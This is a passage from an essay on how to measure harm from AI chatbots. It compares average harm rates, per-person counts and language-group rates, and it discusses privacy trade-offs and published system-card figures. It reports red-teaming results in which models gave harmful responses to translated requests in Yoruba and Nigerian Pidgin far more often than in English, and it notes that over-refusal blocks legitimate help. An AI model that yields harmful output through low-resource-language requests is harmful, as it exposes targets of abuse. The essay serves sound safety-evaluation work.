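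Hakami and colleagues propose ARI, a system for handling reports on social platforms. The platform would keep deleted posts for a set time, such as six months, so an abuser couldn't destroy the evidence. A victim would receive a signed and dated receipt and, if other users confirmed the abuse, a certificate. This responds to a common complaint in the interviews. One student who reported harassment on Discord was told the company would look into it and heard nothing more, much as Jane Doe says happened with OpenAI.

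To discourage false reports, ARI could charge a deposit, which the victim would get back if reviewers agreed that the post was abusive. The deposit seems likely to deter poor or frightened victims more than determined harassers, although the proposal allows exemptions, for example for minors. Hakami and colleagues did not test the system. An AI developer has a simpler check, since text that its model never wrote would not match any of the model's outputs.

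The two sources can also give a rough estimate of the total number of targets, including those both miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the developer's count found 60 targets, reports found 30, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 × 30 / 10 = 180. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Heavily abused people are probably more likely to be on both, in which case 180 would be too low.

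### Privacy, criticism and harm elsewhere

A per-target count requires a developer to keep records about people who never agreed to use its product. If a list of targets leaked, harassers could use it, as they could a researcher's dataset. A record of which accounts write hostile things about a politician is also a list of the politician's critics, and a government could demand it. This seems the most serious objection to counting by target.

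One option is to count only people who ask to be counted. YouTube does this with faces, and according to Rijo it doesn't store data on people who appear in scanned videos but haven't enrolled. It deletes a face template when the person turns the feature off, or at most three years after they last signed in. But a woman who doesn't know that 200 accounts are using a chatbot to abuse her has no reason to enrol.

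Another option is to replace each name with a code, count the codes, and let staff decode only those above the threshold. The developer would delete the other codes when the counting period ended. This would keep employees from browsing the list out of curiosity. But whoever held the key could still look up any name, so it would not stop a government with a court order.

Anthropic has already made this trade-off with Clio. When it uses Clio for research, it discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. Discarding small groups protects individuals, but it would also remove the long conversation in version C. For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes, allows results to be traced to accounts, and limits access to a small number of authorised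 staff. A per-target count could run under the same restrictions, with its data deleted after a short period. The case for it is much stronger for threats and sexual images than for insults.

The second objection is that public figures attract legitimate criticism. A senator who has just voted for an unpopular law will get more hostile responses than almost any private citizen, and many of those responses will be fair. YouTube handles this case by case, weighing parody and satire before it removes a video and letting uploaders dispute a claim on grounds that include public interest.

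A developer could likewise count only threats, sexual content and false accusations as harm, and not criticism. It should also avoid blocking a name automatically when the count gets high. Otherwise a politician's supporters could request abuse of the politician until the chatbot refused to discuss the politician at all.

The third objection is that the developer can't see what happens to a response afterwards. A user might send one insulting paragraph to a thousand people, or ask for 300 and send none. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio covers only conversations, and that it can miss misuse spread across different companies' models. Reports from victims fill some of this gap, but a per-target count still measures only how much harmful material a model has produced about someone. The effect on that person can be much larger or smaller.

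### Rates for groups

A group rate is the share of harmful responses within one group, and the worst-group rate is the highest of these. The groups can be users who share a language, communities that the responses are about, or kinds of target. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's responses are in English with a harm rate of 0.01%, and 5% are in another language with a harm rate of 0.1%. Speakers of the second language face ten times the risk that English speakers do, but the overall rate is only 0.0145%.

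The opposite can happen too, when a model appears safe in a language because it barely understands it. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English, many of them specific to Nigeria, and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They gave them to six models, all of them fairly old by now. Native speakers judged whether each response was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. The results for three of the models in English and Yoruba were:

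| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |

GPT-4o Mini was much less safe in Yoruba. Qwen3 32B's harm rate in Yoruba was the lowest in the table, but only because it understood just 8% of the requests. A Qwen model that understood Yoruba better could easily have a higher harm rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only one of the three whose low rate in Yoruba probably reflects safety.

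The comprehension figures also have problems. GPT-4o Mini apparently understood Yoruba better than English, which is hard to believe. Its refusals and understood requests in English add up to 97%, so the annotators may have counted most of its refusals as failures to understand. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8% of them. It sometimes just repeated the request, and repeating a hateful request can produce hateful text.

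The models understood more in Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, so the comparison is easier to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful responses to 31% of the requests in Pidgin and 16% in English, and refused about as often in both. Among the Pidgin requests, those for cultural stereotypes drew harmful responses most often, 44% of the time across all six models.

### Graders that work better in some languages

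Anyanwu and colleagues used human annotators because automatic graders are unreliable in these languages. A developer that grades millions of responses has to use automatic graders, so its group rates will partly reflect how accurate the graders are in each language.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, on messages that native speakers had written or checked. Some messages were hateful without using slurs or swearing. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, which makes these error rates much higher than they would be on ordinary text. The table shows two of the systems:

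| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems wrongly flagged fewer harmless messages in Hindi than in English or Arabic, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi. A developer that looked only at false alarms would think that Hindi speakers got the fairest treatment. PolyGuard wrongly flagged more harmless messages and missed more hate in Arabic than in English.

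These differences can reverse a comparison between groups. If a chatbot produced 1,000 hateful responses of this kind in English and 1,000 in Arabic, Qwen3Guard 8B would catch about 914 in English and 366 in Arabic. With equal traffic, Arabic would appear to have less than half the harm rate of English. Abuse of one person in Arabic would be harder to detect for the same reason, but grouping by target would still help if the grader caught a few dozen responses about that person.

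A more capable grader doesn't necessarily solve this. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system gave a hateful message a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would get 0.5. Moving from the smaller Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the languages. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

All three authors have ties to a company that sells moderation systems of the kind their paper recommends. This is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but less so about these figures, which come from public tests and openly available models. The safety models were also used outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot.

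### Small samples

The worst-group rate is the highest of several estimates, so chance variation in one small sample can raise it. If two of 20 responses about a group are harmful, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%. With enough groups of that size, one will have a very high measured rate even if the model treats them all alike.

Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10% and drew 100 test cases for each. The measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 cases per language, the gap was still 4.6 points. Reliably detecting one language whose true error rate is 10 points higher than the rest takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

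One recommended test is to shuffle the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the largest gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so the differences are real. The largest gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 expected by chance, so the test gives no evidence that the system's false alarm rate differs between languages.

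The Nigerian study scored about 120 responses for each model in each language. GPT-4o Mini's 23-point increase in Yoruba has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is clearly more than noise. Llama 3.1 8B's 12-point increase in Pidgin is about as large as its margin of error, so it is much less certain.

### Kinds of target, and the person inside the group

A rate by language shows how a model treats the people who use that language, but it doesn't show whom the responses harm. Han and colleagues, in their test of assistants for smart glasses, sorted requests by target instead. The safest of their ten models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, gave unsafe responses to 15.9% of requests overall:

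| Whom the request endangered | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Someone else in view | 10.6% |
| People outside the scene | 16.5% |
| The wearer | 17.7% |
| Nobody identifiable | 22.4% |

The model recognised the harm in 92% of requests that endangered a visible bystander but in only 65% of those that endangered the wearer. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat risks to the wearer as a personal choice. Privacy and psychological harms generally had higher unsafe rates than physical and financial ones, which is worrying for targets of harassment. Responses with no identifiable target don't fit a per-target count, so a developer should report them separately.

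Group rates can reveal harm that a count per person misses. If a chatbot insulted 400 members of a small ethnic group once each, no individual would have a count above 1, but the group's rate would rise. A high group rate can also come mostly from harm to one person. Suppose the woman in version B is a journalist, and the chatbot gives 100,000 responses about journalists that day. If 400 harmful responses are about her and 20 are about other journalists, the group rate is 0.42%, which is 42 times the overall harm rate.

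A developer would notice that, but might conclude that journalists in general were under attack, because the rate would be the same if the 420 responses were about 420 different journalists. A simple check is to recalculate the rate without the person targeted by the most harmful responses. Without the 500 responses that name her, the rate falls to 0.02%. If the group were all women, with 4 million responses a day, her 400 harmful responses would add only 0.01 percentage points to the group's rate, and nobody would have a reason to run the check.

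## The metrics compared, and what averages are good for

The table below scores versions A, B and C of the example deployment on the main metrics from the earlier sections. Every harmful response has a severity of 1. Except for the 400 that harm one person, each comes from a different user's conversation.

| Metric | A: 1,000 people harmed once each | B: 400 responses about one woman | C: 400 responses to one user |
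|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| CVaR over the worst 5% of responses | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Conversations with any harm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 601 |
| Users whose conversations contain any harm | 1,000 | 800 | 601 |
| Most harmful responses in one user's conversations | 1 | 2 | 400 |
| Most harm to any one person | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| That person's share of all harm | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |
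| CVaR over the worst-off 100 people | 1 | 4.99 | 4.99 |

CVaR over responses gives no information beyond the harm rate here. The 500,000 worst responses (5%) include all 1,000 harmful ones, no matter whom they harm, so CVaR equals the harm rate divided by 5%.

Counting conversations or users can make concentrated harm look smaller. A developer that promised to reduce the number of affected users could present version B as a 20% improvement on version A and version C as a 40% improvement, without preventing any harmful responses. If the total number of harmful responses stays the same, the number of people affected falls as each person receives more of them.

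Dividing the total by the number of people harmed gives a hint of this, since the result is 1 in version A and 1.66 in versions B and C. But it would also be 1.66 if 399 people had been harmed twice and 202 once, which is much less alarming. Only the distribution over the people harmed, such as its maximum or top share, shows that one person was harmed 400 times. The count has to include people who have never used the chatbot, because the highest count for any user in version B is only 2.

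CVaR over people uses more of the distribution than the maximum does. The developer adds up the harm to each of a million people and averages the 100 highest totals. In versions B and C this gives (400 + 99) / 100 = 4.99, which is a weaker signal than a maximum of 400. The score would be the same if 99 people had each suffered five harmful responses and one had suffered four.

The developer also has to choose whether CVaR covers a fixed number of people or a fixed share. If version C grew to ten million users with the same risk for each, it would have about ten long conversations like the first. CVaR over the worst-off 100 people would rise from 4.99 to 40.9, although nobody would be in more danger. CVaR over the worst-off 0.01% would stay at 4.99. A fixed share is therefore fairer to large companies, but the developer must then decide how many people it could have harmed, which is unclear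 when some of them aren't users.

### What each metric costs

| Metric | Data needed | Noise | Cost to privacy | How to improve the score without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | Random responses | Low in a large sample | Low | Add harmless traffic |
| CVaR over responses | Random responses with severity scores | Higher, since fewer responses count | Low | Add harmless traffic |
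| Share of conversations with harm | Whole conversations | Low | Moderate | Make users start new conversations more often |
| Share of users with harm | Conversations linked by account | Low, but false alarms inflate it | High | Count inactive accounts as users |
| Most harm in one user's conversations | Every conversation, linked by account | High | High | Count over a shorter period |
| Most harm to any one person | Every response, linked by target | High | Highest, since it covers people who never signed up | Match names less carefully |
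| CVaR over people | The same as for the maximum | Lower than for the maximum | Highest | Match names less carefully |

The conversation metric is easy to manipulate. If each response has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, 18% of conversations with 200 responses contain at least one harmful response, compared with 2% of conversations with 20. A developer could cut the rate from 18% to 2% by making everyone start a new chat after 20 responses, even though users would receive as many harmful responses as before.

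A developer scores better on the count by target when its name matching is worse. If a team learned to connect a victim's nickname with her full name, its highest count would jump, and managers who watched only that number would think the model had become more dangerous. Yu and colleagues similarly complain that safety benchmarks encourage developers to work on the metric instead of the harm it stands for. Developers may do this without intending to, because a team under pressure to lower a number tends to prefer changes that lower it.

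Measuring the maximum also takes far more data than measuring the other metrics. A developer could get a rough harm rate from 1% of responses. But if it graded every conversation of a random 1% of users, it would have a 99% chance of missing the worst-affected user in version C. It would have to run at least a simple first check on every user.

Linking conversations doesn't always require keeping them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, which are currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In its tests of risk spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

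Such notes could support a count per user. They would be less intrusive than full transcripts and give a reviewer more to check than a running total. But the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, and a false note about someone's intentions could affect how the chatbot treats them in later conversations. The notes also describe the user, so they would do little for a victim who had never used ChatGPT.

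### The case for averages

In version C, 600 of the 601 people harmed are not in the long conversation. A developer that looked only at the worst-off person would end that conversation and leave 60% of the harm in place.

Averages show changes that affect everyone a little. If an update raised the risk of every response in version C by half, about 300 more people would be harmed each day outside the long conversation. The maximum might rise too, but a developer couldn't tell from the maximum that the problem was general.

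OpenAI's October 2025 update raised ChatGPT's pass rate from 51% to 98% on a test of emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% on a test of responses to delusions, psychosis and mania, according to the company's addendum for that release. The prompts were hard, but gains that large across a whole set of conversations are good evidence that the model's general behaviour had changed, which no single transcript could have shown.

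A smaller change can also matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of responses with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety standard. At ten million responses a day, the increase would mean about 2,000 more disallowed responses each day, and hardly anyone would notice it by reading individual cases.

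A developer can also estimate an average before release, before the model has harmed anybody. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with the new model to predict whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12, while predictions from the hard prompts were correct in 7. The replay method has made some large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the true figure was 35.2. Its median error across several models was only a factor of 1.5.

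Averages are also fairly stable from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation, partly because many rates barely changed.

No comparable forecast exists for the most harm a new model will do to one person. OpenAI's current method of replaying conversations can't produce one, because it removes users' identities first and generates only one new response per conversation.

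### Why a maximum is hard to compare

A maximum is much noisier than an average, and it grows with the number of users. Jones and colleagues point out that the worst case in a deployment depends partly on luck, so even someone who understood the model perfectly couldn't forecast it perfectly.

How fast the maximum grows depends on how harm is distributed. Suppose the chance that a user receives more than x harmful responses in a day is proportional to 1/x², so that passing 20 is a quarter as likely as passing 10. The typical maximum then grows with the square root of the number of users:

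| Users | Typical daily maximum (median) | Lower on one day in ten | Higher on one day in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | Below 22 | Above 102 |
| 100 million | 400 | Below 219 | Above 1,026 |

Every user in the table faces the same risk, but a newspaper that ranked the two companies by their worst case would call the larger one ten times as dangerous. Even within one company, an overnight fall in the maximum from 100 to 25 could be due to chance.

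By comparison, if 1,000 separate failures are expected in a day, chance will usually move the count by no more than about 6%. The harm rate can have the same problem, since one long conversation like version C's adds 400 failures at once. But the harm rate doesn't rise just because a company has more users.

This makes averages useful for comparing models, as long as the test stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports pass rates on hard harassment prompts of 71% for GPT-5.1, 81% for GPT-5.2, 79% for GPT-5.4 and 82% for GPT-5.5. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is clearly an improvement, but the later changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

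The figures stop being comparable when the method changes. In April 2026 OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would break its harassment policy, or 56 per 100,000. In July it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says changes to its method make the April estimates unsuitable for comparison, and when it measured both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent fall therefore seems to come from the change in method.

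### A guard against steering by anecdote

One shocking case shows that something can happen, but not how often, or whether it is becoming more common. A developer that reacts to each case in the news may also do more harm than good. After a story like the teacher's, it might block every request that names a private individual. This would stop some abuse, but it would also stop the teacher from getting help with a letter to the police about the pupil.

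A list of victims leaves out the people whom a new safeguard prevents from getting help. An average over legitimate requests would show how often that happens. Anthropic reports how often Claude Opus 5 refuses harmless requests as well as how often it responds safely to harmful ones, and OpenAI plots the two rates against each other for GPT-6 Astra.

Individual cases are still needed to check the averages. GPT-5.5 scored 87% on OpenAI's test for hate, down from 94% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. Anyone relying on the average alone would have tried to fix a problem the model may not have had.

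### What developers publish now

OpenAI's forecasts average over responses. At a rate of 8.6 per 100,000, the example deployment would produce 860 harassing responses a day, and the rate would be the same whether those responses concerned 860 different people or one person.

Some published results are not simple averages. In one test of attacks on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all n attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would score 99% against one attempt and 37% against 100. This score is a better guide to what a determined harasser could achieve than the average over single attempts, but it doesn't measure how much abuse any victim receives.

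Developers also test whole conversations. OpenAI uses simulated users to test GPT-5.5 in conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and checks every response against its policies. It publishes the share of responses that comply, which doesn't show whether the failures were spread out or all in one conversation. OpenAI could use the same checks to publish the number of failures in the worst conversation.

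Anthropic's conversation test on elections at least separates two levels of severity, failed and borderline responses. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives extra safety instructions, than through the API without them. A single average for the model would therefore be misleading about both groups of users.

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of users in distress is the closest thing to a published count of people, but it doesn't count people harmed. In the post that gave the estimate, OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Those tests assess responses, so they don't update the estimates of how many users are affected.

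OpenAI evidently has some of the data that a fuller report would need. It says it has automated tools that detect danger visible only across several conversations. It describes these tools as safeguards, but they could probably also count the patterns they find.

Tests based on official rules can also produce an average. Yu and colleagues examine AIR 2024, a benchmark built from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its main result is the share of harmful requests a model refuses. In their wider review, 68% of the 210 benchmarks tested only single exchanges, so they couldn't measure harm that builds up over a conversation.

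Meta's settlement with US states instead requires replies to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours, so a fast average can't hide a large number of slow replies. But the remaining 10% could all come from the same few teenagers, so even this target doesn't protect the person with the worst experience.

### Putting both in one report

A developer could include concentrated harm in its existing reports by publishing how many users per million received at least 10 harmful responses and how many received at least 100. Both figures would be zero in version A and one in versions B and C. Unlike the maximum, these figures wouldn't rise just because the company gained users. A deployment with 100 times as many users and the same risk per user would have about 100 such people, still about one per million.

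This is also an average, taken over people instead of responses, so it has many of the advantages of a harm rate. But it needs enough cases. If a company with a million users found one such person in a day, the true daily average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per million. A company with 100 million users that found 100 could narrow the range to between 0.8 and 1.2 per million. A smaller company could pool several months of data, as long as it didn't count the same person again every day.

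The report would still need the harm rate for each category and the total number of harmful responses. It should also give the maximum, because "at least 100" could mean 100 or 7,000. If the method had changed, the developer could remeasure the previous model with the new method, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Publishing the figures quarterly, with small numbers given as ranges, would make it harder to recognise a victim whose case had been in the news.

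Before release, the developer would mainly use averages to choose between versions of a model. After release, if one person's count was high, somebody would read the responses and decide whether to act, without waiting for the quarterly report.

A single combined safety score could hide harm concentrated on one person. Suppose a developer added the total number of harmful responses to the maximum for one person. Version A would score 1,000 + 1 = 1,001. If an update prevented 800 of the isolated harms but led to 400 harmful responses about one woman, the score would be 600 + 400 = 1,000, a slight improvement. Whether sparing 800 people one harmful response each could justify what happened to her is a moral question, and readers could consider it only if the developer published the two numbers separately.
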